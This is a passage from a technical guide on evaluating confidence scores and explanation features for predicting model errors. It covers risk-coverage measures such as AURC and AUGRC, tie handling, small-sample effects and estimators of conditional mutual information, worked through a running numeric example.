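The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole curve as the selective risk averaged over all coverages. Excess AURC is the AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, which puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If a is the share of answers that are right, the perfect ranking has an AURC of (1 − a) + a ln a, which is 0.034 in the running example.

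*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduces AUGRC, which averages generalised risk instead of selective risk over all coverages. Generalised risk is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all answers, accepted or not. At 60% coverage, 90 of the 600 answers accepted using confidence alone are errors, so the selective risk is 90/600 = 15% and the generalised risk is 90/1,000 = 9%.

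| Summary (lower is better) | Confidence alone | With flag 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.146 | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Excess AURC | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.035 |
| AUGRC | 0.0875 | 0.0740 | 0.0135 |

Excess AURC gives the same gain as AURC because the baseline and the full model rank the same answers, so the perfect ranking is the same for both. AUGRC also adds little here. Traub and colleagues proved that, with accuracy a,

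AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

AUGRC is half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or only one is wrong and it has the higher score. If both models rank the same answers, a is the same for both, and the gain in AUGRC is the gain in AUROC multiplied by a(1 − a), so reporting both gains does not add a second result. For flag 1, the gain in AUGRC is 0.072 × 0.1875 = 0.0135.

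AUROC and risk-based measures can disagree when producing the explanation changes the model's answers, as can happen when a language model writes out its reasoning first. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that a method can raise its AUROC by making the model worse, if the new errors are easy to detect. AURC and AUGRC also penalise the model's errors, so they are safer for such comparisons.

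### How much a confident error counts

An error raises the selective risk at every coverage that includes it, so errors near the top of the ranking add the most to AURC. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the exact weight in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. An error on an answer has weight −ln u, where u is the share of all answers ranked at or above it, and these weights average 1. The weight is 2.3 a tenth of the way down the list, 0.69 halfway down and 0.11 nine tenths of the way down. With 1,000 answers, an error in first place has 7.5 times the average weight. In AUGRC the weight falls linearly, from twice the average at the top to zero at the bottom.

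If a feature swaps a wrong answer in first place with a right one in the middle of a list of 1,000, AURC falls by 0.0068. If it swaps a wrong answer in the middle with a right one in last place, AURC falls by only 0.0007. AUGRC falls by 0.0005 in both cases.

Traub and colleagues argue that AURC overweights confident errors. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, one method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, but the other had the better AURC. This was largely due to four of the first method's 446 errors, which it ranked among its most confident predictions. The images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. An explanation feature that lowered the ranking of a few of these images would greatly improve AURC, although the classifier's answers may have been reasonable. In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to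 AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets.

The weight on confident errors suits users who accept only a small share of answers, because those are the errors they will encounter. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) kept excess AURC as a headline measure for this reason, though the two measures ranked methods similarly there anyway, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A user with a fixed coverage needs neither measure, since the risk at that coverage gives each accepted error the same weight. All of these measures treat errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every coverage and still differ in how serious their errors are.

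### Tied scores

Tied scores are common. A flag has two values, agreement among five sampled answers has only a few, and many softmax probabilities round to 1. If a program breaks ties by file order, the risk-coverage curve depends on that order. In the running example, confidence alone has an AURC of 0.146 if ties are broken at random, about 0.06 if the right answers come first within each level, and 0.30 if the wrong ones do. With the right answers first, confidence alone would beat the full model's 0.111 without any new information.

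The remedy is to compute the expected risk under random ordering. Suppose the user has accepted t answers with a errors, and the next g answers are tied and contain b errors. After accepting j of the tied answers, the expected risk is

(a + j·b/g) / (t + j).

At 60% coverage this gives (50 + 100 × 200/500)/600 = 15%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) both use this formula, and the second warns that sorting ties by correctness makes the risk look lower than it is.

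The code of Jaeger and colleagues joins the points between tied groups with straight lines. This removes the dependence on file order but introduces a smaller error. The true curve lies above these lines between the points, so they underestimate the area under it, especially for a model with few distinct scores. The straight lines lower AURC from 0.146 to 0.138 for confidence alone and from 0.111 to 0.109 with flag 1, so the gain shrinks from 0.035 to 0.029.

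The range of coverages included in the area can also affect which score has the better AURC. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, compared a model's uncertainty about its final answer at the last step of its reasoning with a yes-or-no flag for whether that uncertainty fell at every step. Across eight combinations of language model and maths benchmark, the last-step uncertainty had the better AUROC in all eight. It had the better AURC in six or seven, depending on the range of coverages, which the paper that proposed the flag did not state. Similarly, Kuboyama found that two ways of adding up the area in AUGRC can favour different models.

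### Small samples

At low coverage, risk is estimated from few answers. If a user accepts 100 of 1,000 answers and the true risk is 5%, the expected number of errors is five, and the standard error of the measured risk is 2.2 points. AURC is affected by this noise because it gives these coverages as much weight as any others.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues studied the usual estimator of AURC, which replaces the weight −ln u with a sum based on each answer's rank in the sample. They showed that the estimated weights are biased in finite samples but converge to the true ones. The weights are most uncertain at the top of the ranking. With 1,000 answers, the mean squared error of the weight is about 0.001 for the middle answer and 1.6 for the first. They proved that the error in AURC shrinks at least as fast as √(ln n / n), so going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers cuts this bound by a factor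 of 2.7, compared with 3.2 for the usual 1/√n rate. They also tested SELE, an older approximation, on samples of 8 to 1,024 answers. SELE underestimated AURC, twice SELE usually overestimated it, and larger samples did not reliably help.

Pooling scores from different cross-validation folds creates another problem, because the AURC of the pooled scores can differ appreciably from the average over folds. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), which recalibrated its classifier separately in each fold, warns of this.

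Labels can also be the bottleneck, for example when experts must mark each answer. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) asked how many labels are needed to decide which of several classifiers has the lowest AUGRC on a fixed set of cases. If two classifiers make identical predictions, as a baseline and a full model always do, their accuracy is tied whatever the labels are. Their AUGRC can still differ because they rank the same errors differently. When comparing confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers, Kuboyama had to read 68–91% of 10,000 labels to be certain which score was best, or 50–67% when any score within 0.0005 of the best was acceptable.

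### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot split the distance between a real curve and the perfect one into five sources. At coverage c, a perfect ranking has an accuracy of 1 as long as c is at most a, and a/c beyond that. The selective-classification gap is this accuracy minus the accuracy the user actually gets. At 60% coverage in the running example, it is 15 points with confidence alone and 11.7 with flag 1. Averaged over all coverages, the gap equals the excess AURC. Rabanser and Papernot proved that it is at most the sum of these terms:

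- **Bayes noise:** the error that remains among the accepted cases even for the best possible classifier, because the input doesn't settle the label.
- **Approximation error:** how far the model falls short of that best classifier on the accepted cases.
- **Ranking error:** the average true chance of being right among the best possible selection of answers, minus the same average among the answers the score selects.
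- **Statistical noise:** the effect of a finite test set, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- **Remaining slack:** imperfect training, new kinds of data, noisy thresholds and ties.

An explanation feature that doesn't change the answers can only change which ones the user accepts, so it affects risk only through ranking error. Because the best possible selection is the same for the baseline and the full model, the reduction in risk equals the reduction in ranking error. Flag 1 therefore removes 3.3 points of ranking error at 60% coverage. The confidence score alone must have had at least that much ranking error at this coverage, but the result doesn't show how much remains.

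The terms overlap, and their sum is an upper limit on the gap. When the question and the answer together determine correctness, as in a maths problem, the ranking error alone equals the whole gap. A weak model's mistakes then also count as approximation error, even though a perfect ranking could still put them last.

### Why recalibration leaves the curve unchanged

A strictly increasing change to the scores keeps the answers in the same order, so the user accepts the same answers at every coverage and the risk cannot change. In the running example, replacing 0.9 with 0.99 and 0.6 with 0.7 would make the confidence score poorly calibrated but would not change its risk-coverage curve.

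Some common recalibration methods change how answers are ranked by confidence. Histogram binning gives every answer in a range the same score, which creates ties and discards information. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, can also create ties. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one number, which preserves the order with two classes but may change it with three. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At temperature 1 the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, and at temperature 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input moves ahead. Such swaps are rare. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently improved the calibration of three networks but barely changed their excess AURC. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most.

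### Measuring the gain at a chosen coverage

The following procedure estimates the gain for a user who plans to accept a fixed share of answers.

1. Choose the coverage before looking at any test results. Picking the coverage with the largest gain afterwards exaggerates the benefit.
2. Train the baseline and the full model, then freeze both.
3. On a separate calibration set, find each model's threshold for the chosen coverage.
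4. Apply the thresholds to the test answers and report the coverage and risk that each model achieves.
5. Rank the same test answers with both models, compute each risk at exactly the chosen coverage using the formula for ties, and subtract.
6. Bootstrap the gain by question, as for AUROC, repeating step 5 on each resample.

Steps 4 and 5 measure different things. A threshold fixed in advance won't give exactly the planned coverage on new data. With 1,000 calibration answers and a 60% target, coverage is usually off by about 1.5 percentage points, and a model that happens to accept fewer answers will tend to have lower risk for that reason alone. Step 5 removes this difference in coverage.

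As with log loss, scoring both models on the same answers in step 5 makes the estimate of the gain more precise. For flag 1 at 60% coverage, with 1,000 test answers, the 3.3-point gain has a standard error of about 1.2 points, compared with about 2.0 if each model had its own test set. The standard error is about 0.7 points at 70% coverage and 1.1 at 50%, so the study would clearly detect the 4.3-point gain but probably miss the 1-point gain.

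A user may instead want to accept as many answers as possible while keeping the risk below a target. *SIFT* (2026) gives a procedure for this, based on earlier work by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv. The user lists K candidate thresholds in advance, counts the errors among the accepted calibration answers at each one, and computes an upper confidence bound on each error rate at level 1 − δ/K. Dividing δ by K ensures that all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The user then takes the lowest threshold whose bound is below the target.

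Suppose the risk limit is 16%, δ is 0.05 and the calibration set is the 1,000 answers of the running example. With flag 1, the measured risk at 70% coverage is 14.3%, but its upper bound is about 17.5%, so that threshold fails. The threshold at 60% coverage passes, with an upper bound of about 15%. Confidence alone gives only two thresholds. One accepts every answer and fails, and the other accepts 50% and passes, with an upper bound of about 13%. The flag therefore lets this user accept 60% of answers instead of 50% under the same guarantee, which holds only if future answers resemble the calibration set.

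## Estimating conditional mutual information

Gains in AUROC and selective risk describe how a feature changes the ranking of answers. Conditional mutual information measures how much uncertainty about correctness the feature removes, whether or not the ranking changes. Its definition is

I(Z;E|C) = H(Z|C) − H(Z|C,E),

where H(Z|C) is the average uncertainty left for someone who knows the confidence score, and H(Z|C,E) is the average left for someone who also knows the explanation features. The uncertainty about an outcome with probability p is its entropy,

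h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain.

### Counting

In the running example, the entropy is 0.469 bits at confidence 0.9 and 0.971 bits at confidence 0.6, so H(Z|C) is 0.720 bits. Flag 1 divides the answers into four groups.

| Confidence | Flag 1 | Share of answers | Right | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | not raised | 40% | 95% | 0.286 |
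| 0.9 | raised | 10% | 70% | 0.881 |
| 0.6 | not raised | 20% | 75% | 0.811 |
| 0.6 | raised | 30% | 50% | 1.000 |

The average of the entropies, weighted by the shares, is 0.665 bits, so flag 1 adds 0.055 bits. This equals the 0.038 nats from the likelihood-ratio statistic. The same calculation without the confidence score gives the information in each feature alone.

| Feature | Information alone (bits) | Information beyond confidence (bits) |
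|---|---|---|
| Flag 1 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Flag 2 | 0.014 | 0 |
| The warning sign from the earlier example | 0 | 0.022 |

Flag 1 alone provides 0.102 bits of information about model errors, slightly more than the confidence score's 0.091 bits, but 0.047 bits of flag 1's information repeat the score. All of flag 2's information repeats the score. The warning sign provides no information alone but some beyond confidence, so subtracting one column from the other does not always measure overlap.

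Counting overstates the information on average. If the full table has r more error rates to estimate than the baseline table, the excess is about r/(2n) nats. For one flag at two confidence levels, r is 2 and the excess is only 0.0014 bits with 1,000 answers. The excess is much larger if a researcher adds ten flags that are coin flips. They create 1,024 possible patterns at each confidence level, which has only 500 answers. About 61% of the answers are then alone in their cell, where the error rate must be 0% or 100%, so the estimate includes no uncertainty about them. The estimate is about 0.58 bits, ten times what flag 1 really adds.

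Continuous features make this much worse. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a simple argument that if each of K variables has a range A, and the joint distribution has details of size a, an accurate estimate needs far more than (A/a)^K samples. An attribution vector for a 300-word text has 300 entries, and recording only whether each is high or low already allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

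Choosing the bins carefully helps when there are only a few features. Marx, Yang and van Leeuwen (2021), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures using Multi-Dimensional Adaptive Histograms*, add a cut only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to describe the cut. They also give a value that occurs many times its own bin, which suits softmax scores that often round to exactly 1. The time needed to find the best bins grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so they improve the bins greedily, one dimension at a time.

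### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators replace fixed bins with a neighbourhood around each answer that shrinks where data are dense. Stefan Frenzel and Bernd Pompe proposed the version for conditional mutual information, and Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, adapted it to data that mix yes-or-no variables with continuous ones. With correctness, confidence and explanation features as the three variables, their estimator works as follows:

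1. Define the distance between two answers as the largest difference in any single coordinate of Z, C and E. For answer i, find the distance ρ to its kth nearest neighbour, for example with k = 7.
2. Count the other answers within ρ of answer i in C alone (n_C), in Z and C (n_ZC), and in E and C (n_EC).
3. Compute ξᵢ = ψ(k) − ψ(n_ZC) − ψ(n_EC) + ψ(n_C), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm.
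4. If ties put more than k answers within ρ, use that larger number instead of k, and use logarithms instead of ψ.
5. Average the ξᵢ over all answers, and report zero if the average is negative.

Of the n_C answers with confidence similar to answer i's, n_ZC have the same correctness and n_EC have a similar explanation. If the explanation adds nothing, about n_ZC × n_EC/n_C answers should match on both by chance. The actual number is k, and ξᵢ is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of k to the expected number.

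In the running example, 500 answers have confidence 0.9, of which 50 are wrong and 100 have flag 1 raised. By chance, we would expect 10 to be both wrong and flagged. The table has 30, a ratio of 3, so each of them contributes 1.58 bits. Every cell of this table has many ties, so the method amounts to counting. It gives 0.052 bits rather than 0.055 because it does not count an answer as its own neighbour.

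Step 5 makes a clearly negative estimate look the same as an estimate of exactly zero, so researchers should keep the raw average. A confidence interval is harder to get. Mesner and Shalizi note that nobody knows the estimator's sampling distribution, and an ordinary bootstrap would duplicate some answers, and the method would treat the copies, which are at distance zero from each other, as real ties.

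### Why a nearest-neighbour estimate can fall to zero

Mesner and Shalizi proved that, at a fixed sample size, their estimate converges to zero as the conditioning variable gains dimensions, whatever the true value. The proof assumes that the added dimensions keep bringing new variation. As such dimensions are added, fewer answers lie close together, and eventually only the k neighbours of answer i are within ρ of it, so n_C falls to k. The counts n_ZC and n_EC lie between k and n_C, so they also equal k, and the four terms cancel.

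The theorem applies if the baseline contains many signals. It does not cover the usual case, where C is one number and E has many dimensions, but the formula fails there too. Suppose there are 1,000 answers and the features are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. With k = 7, the typical distance ρ is about 1.3 for ten features and 3.4 for 300. Right and wrong answers differ by 1 in Z, and confidence scores differ by at most 1, so every answer lies within ρ of every other on both. Then n_ZC and n_C both equal n − 1, n_EC equals k, and ξᵢ is zero, so the estimate would be zero even if the features identified every error.

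Rescaling the features can make the method fail in the opposite direction. If 300 independent features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is about 0.87. Neighbours must now match in correctness, but a two-class classifier's confidence ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so n_C still includes every answer. The method therefore no longer holds confidence fixed and estimates I(Z;E) instead of I(Z;E|C), which counts re-encoded confidence as new information. Real features are correlated, so both failures start at higher dimensions than these figures suggest.

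Witter and Houghton (2024), in *Nearest-Neighbours Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information*, expand a ball around each answer separately in Z, C and E until each ball contains h answers. They then count the answers in the overlaps between balls. This avoids comparing distances across variables, so the scale of E has no effect on how closely confidence has to match. Ties, which a yes-or-no variable always produces, need an extra rule.

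Witter and Houghton also show how to calculate the estimate's upward bias when the explanation adds nothing. Suppose that, of the 20 answers nearest to a given answer in confidence, 10 are near it in correctness and 10 are near it in explanation. If the two groups overlapped at random, the average logarithm of the overlap ratio would be 0.039 bits instead of zero, partly because the given answer is always in both groups. Those 0.039 bits are most of what flag 1 adds. They compute this expected value for each answer from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing balls from an urn without replacement, and subtract it.

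They choose the h that gives the largest corrected estimate. They warn that this inflates the result when the true information is low, because the maximum then picks out noise. Explanation features often add little, so fixing h in advance is safer here.

### Classifiers and redrawn explanations

Another approach turns the problem into classification. It compares the real data with redrawn data, which keep each answer's correctness and confidence but replace its explanation with one drawn from answers with the same confidence. Conditional mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a triple (Z, E, C) in the real data and its probability in the redrawn data. For wrong answers at confidence 0.9 with flag 1 raised, the real data contain 30 and the redrawn data would contain 50 × 20% = 10 on average, which is the same ratio of 3.

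A classifier can learn this ratio without estimating either probability. With equal numbers of real and redrawn triples, the ideal classifier gives this triple a probability of 0.75 of being real, so the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The explanation can be a vector of any length, because the classifier takes the whole vector as input.

The difficult step is redrawing E given C. Molavipour, Bassi and Skoglund (2020), in *Neural Estimators for Conditional Mutual Information Using Nearest Neighbors Sampling*, use nearest neighbours only for this step. Applied to error prediction, their method is:

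1. Split the answers into training and test sets.
2. In the training set, set aside m answers at random. For each one, find the k remaining answers with the closest confidence, and combine its Z and C with each of their explanations. This gives m × k redrawn triples.
3. Train a neural network to distinguish real triples from redrawn ones.
4. Redraw triples in the test set in the same way, and convert the network's outputs into ratios, correcting for any difference in the numbers of real and redrawn triples.
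5. Average the logarithm of the ratio over the real test triples.

This step suits error prediction well, because finding answers with similar confidence means comparing single numbers.

The average in step 5 can be too high or too low. An alternative subtracts from it the logarithm of the average ratio on redrawn triples. Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan showed that this difference can't exceed the true information if both averages are exact and the redrawn triples are correct, so under those conditions a poor classifier can only understate it. With a finite test set, the logarithm of an estimated average is biased downward, which pushes the estimate up. Averaging the results of repeated runs therefore doesn't give a lower bound, as Molavipour and colleagues point out. They also clip the network's outputs away from 0 and 1, which reduces the variance but limits how much information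 the method can report.

Errors in redrawing E can make useless features look informative. Suppose a researcher shuffles the explanations across all answers without regard to confidence. For flag 2, the classifier could then learn that the real flags appear mostly on low-confidence answers and the shuffled ones don't. A perfect classifier would give an estimate of 0.125 bits, all of it because flag 2 re-encodes confidence. *CCMI* (Mukherjee, Asnani and Kannan, 2019) proves that subtracting a second divergence, between real and redrawn pairs (E, C) without correctness, removes this error exactly. For flag 2 the second divergence is also 0.125 bits, which leaves zero.

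Their preferred estimator needs no redrawing given C. It uses the identity

I(Z;E|C) = I(Z;C,E) − I(Z;C),

and estimates each term with a classifier that distinguishes real data from data in which a plain shuffle has broken the link with Z. For flag 1 the terms are 0.146 and 0.091 bits. The classifier has to be non-linear, since shuffling leaves the distribution of each variable unchanged and only the combinations differ.

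Mukherjee and colleagues compared this estimator with a standard nearest-neighbour one on simulated data in which two one-dimensional variables depended on each other and on a third with up to 200 dimensions. On linear data, the nearest-neighbour estimates fell sharply as the dimension grew, and at 20 dimensions even 50,000 samples did not correct them. The classifier estimates remained reasonable at 100 dimensions. On non-linear data, the classifier estimates were close to the truth up to about 20 dimensions and inaccurate beyond that. Only the conditioning variable had many dimensions in these tests, whereas in error prediction E does. The results still partly apply, because I(Z;C,E) also relates one variable to a long vector, and I(Z;C) is easier to estimate than its counterpart in the simulations.

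Each of the two terms is a lower bound with high probability, but their difference is not a bound. If the classifiers returned 0.140 and 0.075 bits for flag 1, both would be too low, yet the difference, 0.065, would be too high. With 5,000 samples and 100 dimensions, Mukherjee and colleagues treated any estimate above zero as a sign of dependence. Precision was 0.84, so about one in six detections was false, and recall was 0.86.

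The conditional mutual information I(Z;E|C) can be written as I(Z;C,E) − I(Z;C), where neither term can exceed 1 bit because Z is a yes-or-no variable. It can also be written as I(E;Z,C) − I(E;C), but both of those terms are infinite if E exactly determines a continuous confidence score, as a full vector of Shapley values does.

### The difference between two log losses

The remaining approach reuses the cross-fitted baseline and full models. The expected log loss of any predictor equals the uncertainty that remains given its inputs, plus a gap that measures how far its probabilities are from the true ones. The gap is the average of

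p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the true probability of a right answer given the predictor's inputs and q is the probability it reports. The gap is never negative and is zero only if the predictor is perfect. If L stands for expected log loss and G for the gap, then

L_base = H(Z|C) + G_base,
L_full = H(Z|C,E) + G_full.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

L_base − L_full = I(Z;E|C) + G_base − G_full.

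A poor full model therefore understates the information, and a poor baseline overstates it. If the two gaps are equal, the errors cancel.

Both errors can be large in the running example. Suppose the confidence score is 0.99 for answers that are right 90% of the time and 0.7 for answers that are right 60% of the time, and a researcher uses these scores directly as the baseline's probabilities. The baseline gap is then 0.12 bits. Flag 2 adds nothing, but a full model that contains it and learns the true rates will seem to add 0.12 bits, more than twice what flag 1 really adds. Suppose instead that the full model is an unpenalised logistic regression with flag 1 and 100 useless features, trained on 1,000 answers. The useless features increase log loss on new answers by about 0.07 bits, so the measured gain is about −0.02 bits even though flag 1 is informative.

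The remedy is to fit the baseline carefully, even though it has only one input. Estimating how accuracy varies with one number is easy with a few thousand answers, for example by fitting a smooth curve, so G_base can be close to zero. The difference in log loss is then a cautious estimate, on average at most slightly above the true information, and improving the full model can only bring it closer. The full model with the lowest held-out loss gives the best estimate, but researchers should choose it on separate answers, because picking the best of many on the test set also inflates the estimate.

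*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for ordinary mutual information, where inconsistencies between separately trained density models bias the estimate. A similar inconsistency is easy to check for here, because among answers with similar confidence, the full model's probabilities should average to the baseline's probability. If they don't, at least one model is wrong. Training a single network that sometimes receives E and sometimes a blank in its place may reduce the mismatch.

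### Usable information

The gaps above are errors if the aim is to measure I(Z;E|C), but part of what should be measured if the aim is to find how much a particular kind of predictor can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea. It takes a class V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and defines the V-entropy of an outcome as the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach. V-information is the drop in V-entropy when the predictors receive an extra input. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information.

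V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing an input can increase its V-information about a target. The limit on what explanations can add therefore does not apply, and a heat map can add a lot of V-information for a linear classifier that already has the image.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended the measure to a known baseline in *Conditional probing*. In the notation used here, conditional V-information is

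I_V(E → Z | C) = H_V(Z|C) − H_V(Z|C,E).

They used it to ask what a language model's internal layers add to its input word embeddings, and found that parts of speech were accessible in deeper layers than researchers had thought. They compare held-out losses in the same way but make a narrower claim, so a researcher who reports "0.04 bits for logistic regression" doesn't have to argue that logistic regression is close to the best possible predictor.

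Conditional V-information can be positive for a feature computed entirely from the confidence score. Suppose a score takes the values 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 equally often, and the answers are right 60%, 90% and 60% of the time. The best logistic regression on the score alone predicts 70% for every answer, with a loss of 0.881 bits. Adding the square of the score as a feature lets the model fit all three rates, and the loss falls to 0.804. The square adds 0.078 usable bits, more than flag 1, although it contains no information beyond the score. To prevent this, V should include flexible functions of C even if it allows only simple functions of E.

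*REV* (2023), by Chen, Brahman and colleagues, applies conditional V-information to written explanations. It measures how much information an explanation adds about the label it supports, not about whether the answer is correct. The baseline is a "vacuous" explanation that restates the question and the label as a sentence, so an explanation that only rephrases the answer scores near zero. To use the same idea for error prediction, a researcher would replace the vacuous explanation with the confidence score.

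REV also gives each explanation a value, the log ratio of the full model's probability for the actual outcome to the baseline's. In the running example, flag 1 on a confident answer is worth log₂(0.3/0.1) = 1.58 bits if the answer is wrong and log₂(0.7/0.9) = −0.36 bits if it is right. These values average to the conditional information and help identify which explanations produced the gain. Single values are noisy, and a few large ones can account for most of a small average.

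### What recent benchmarks found

Two recent studies compared estimators of mutual information on high-dimensional data where the true value is known. Neither tested estimates of conditional mutual information, so their results are evidence about the individual terms of a difference such as I(Z;C,E) − I(Z;C).

Foresti and colleagues tested seven estimators and found that none was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate and needed the least computation in low dimensions and with small samples. Neural methods that train a classifier or a similar network worked better on long vectors but poorly on raw images. Estimators based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, were the most accurate when the information being estimated was large and the data had many dimensions, but they needed the most data.

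For explanation features, the most useful result from Foresti and colleagues is that estimates were more accurate when the data were compressed first. They paired images from the same class, so that the true information between the images was known, and used a trained network to reduce each image to a short vector. With 16 numbers per image, the standard nearest-neighbour estimator was within 0.01 nats of the true value at every level of information, and the classifier-type methods were within 0.03. When the classifier-type methods worked on raw images of handwritten digits, most errors were between 0.2 and 1.4 nats. They therefore recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators.

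Some methods failed badly in the same 16-number test. Another nearest-neighbour estimator had an error equal to the true value at every level, as if it had always returned zero. One of the diffusion methods was off by about 4 nats when the true information was zero. With 512 numbers per image, the nearest-neighbour methods exceeded the time limit, and the classifier-type methods had errors of 0.02 to 0.05 nats when the true information was above zero. Those errors are small compared with the true values of 0.5 to 2.3 nats, but similar in size to the 0.038 nats that flag 1 adds.

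Abdelaleem and colleagues studied when neural estimators of mutual information can work with few samples. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits of information through hidden variables, and varied the number of those variables. With 10 hidden variables, a few hundred samples were enough to estimate the information accurately. With 100, the estimators recovered only part of it even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 they failed. The number of samples needed therefore depends on how many underlying dimensions contain the dependence, not on the length of the vectors. Estimation could be easy for an attribution vector with 300 entries if the sign of a model error is one broad pattern, such as weight on the background, and hopeless if it is many faint ones.

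They also propose a check for real data, where nobody knows the true value:

1. Estimate the information on all the data, then on random halves, thirds and so on, down to tenths.
2. Plot the estimates against the number of parts.
3. If they lie close to a straight line, extend the line to zero parts, which stands for unlimited data, and report that value with its margin of error.
4. If the line bends, report that the estimate failed.

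They stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, but report the estimate on the training data at that point. This worked in their tests, where the true value was several bits, but it is poorly suited to small gains. Fitting noise raises the training estimate, so the held-out estimate is safer for testing whether a gain is above zero.

### Choosing an estimator

The number of features and the number of labelled answers largely determine which estimators are practical. The limits below are rough.

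| Explanation features | Labelled answers | Estimator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or a few flags or categories | At least 10 or so in each cell | Counting | Overstates when cells are small |
| Up to about 5 continuous features | Hundreds to a few thousand | Nearest neighbours | Depends on how the features are scaled |
| Tens to hundreds of features | Thousands | Difference in held-out log loss, with a penalised or tree-based full model | Understates if the full model is weak |
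| Whole texts or heat maps | Thousands | Compression, then difference in held-out log loss | Compression may discard the signal |

The difference in log loss is the best default for error prediction because the baseline is easy to fit and the direction of the remaining error is known. A classifier that separates real triples from redrawn ones learns the same ratio less directly, but it gives a useful second estimate with at least 5,000 answers. If the two estimates differ by more than their margins of error, neither is reliable yet.

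For an unpenalised full model, the earlier formula for overfitting gives a minimum sample size. Fitting k useless weights to n answers raises the loss on new answers by k/(2n) nats, so a gain as large as flag 1's exceeds this increase only with more than about 13 answers per weight. With 300 features, a positive measured gain therefore requires almost 4,000 answers. Penalising the weights or compressing the features lowers this minimum. Methods that compress the features without regard to correctness, such as principal components, can discard the few directions that predict errors. Compression that uses correctness avoids this but needs a separate set of answers.

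### Checks with shuffled and planted features

An estimator should return zero for features that add no information and the correct amount for features that do. Researchers can test both on their own data.

For the first check, they shuffle the explanations among answers with nearly the same confidence and rerun the whole procedure, including any compression and tuning. The shuffled features still carry information about the confidence score but have no further link with correctness, so the estimate should be close to zero. Shuffling across all answers is a weaker check. It detects overfitting but destroys the link between explanations and confidence, so a procedure with a poor baseline can pass even if its estimates on the real data include information already in the confidence score. The spread of estimates over a few hundred shuffles shows how large a value can arise by chance.

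The second check is to add a signal of known size to the shuffled features, such as an artificial flag that appears on 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, regardless of confidence. In the running example this flag would add 0.044 bits, and the same calculation gives the amount for any set of confidence scores. If the estimator returns about 0.04 bits, it can find a signal of this size among that many features. If it returns 0.02, it probably also understates the real gain. If it returns zero, then a zero for the real features is no evidence that they are useless.

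Most learners find a single artificial column more easily than information spread thinly over many features, so the planted signal should resemble the expected one. A researcher who expects a diffuse pattern can shift 50 features slightly on wrong answers instead of adding one flag. If the features are correlated, the true amount of planted information has no simple formula, but the researcher can compute it by simulation.

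## Ways of holding confidence fixed

The gain from an explanation feature is always measured against a baseline. If the baseline makes poor use of the confidence score, the explanation features get credit for information the user already had. Many studies control for confidence in other ways, such as matching answers by confidence or subtracting what confidence predicts, but the measured gain can still include the effect of confidence without researchers noticing.

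### What the baseline should contain

A logistic regression with C as its only term assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer change linearly with C. Splines and isotonic regression relax this assumption. A spline joins short polynomial pieces into one smooth curve, which can level off or turn down. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls, so it suits only scores for which accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If the 30 most confident training answers were all correct, its top step predicts 100%, and a single held-out error there makes the baseline's log loss infinite. Capping the predictions at, say, 99% avoids this.

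A flexible curve also removes the effect of a confidence score's arbitrary scale. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, converted the same average token log-probability into a confidence score in four ways for 300 maths problems, 63% of which the model got right. All four scores rank the problems identically, but one puts every problem between 0.802 and 0.818 and another between 0.475 and 0.500. They are four different baselines if used directly as probabilities. Isotonic regression depends only on the ranking, so it turns all four into the same baseline.

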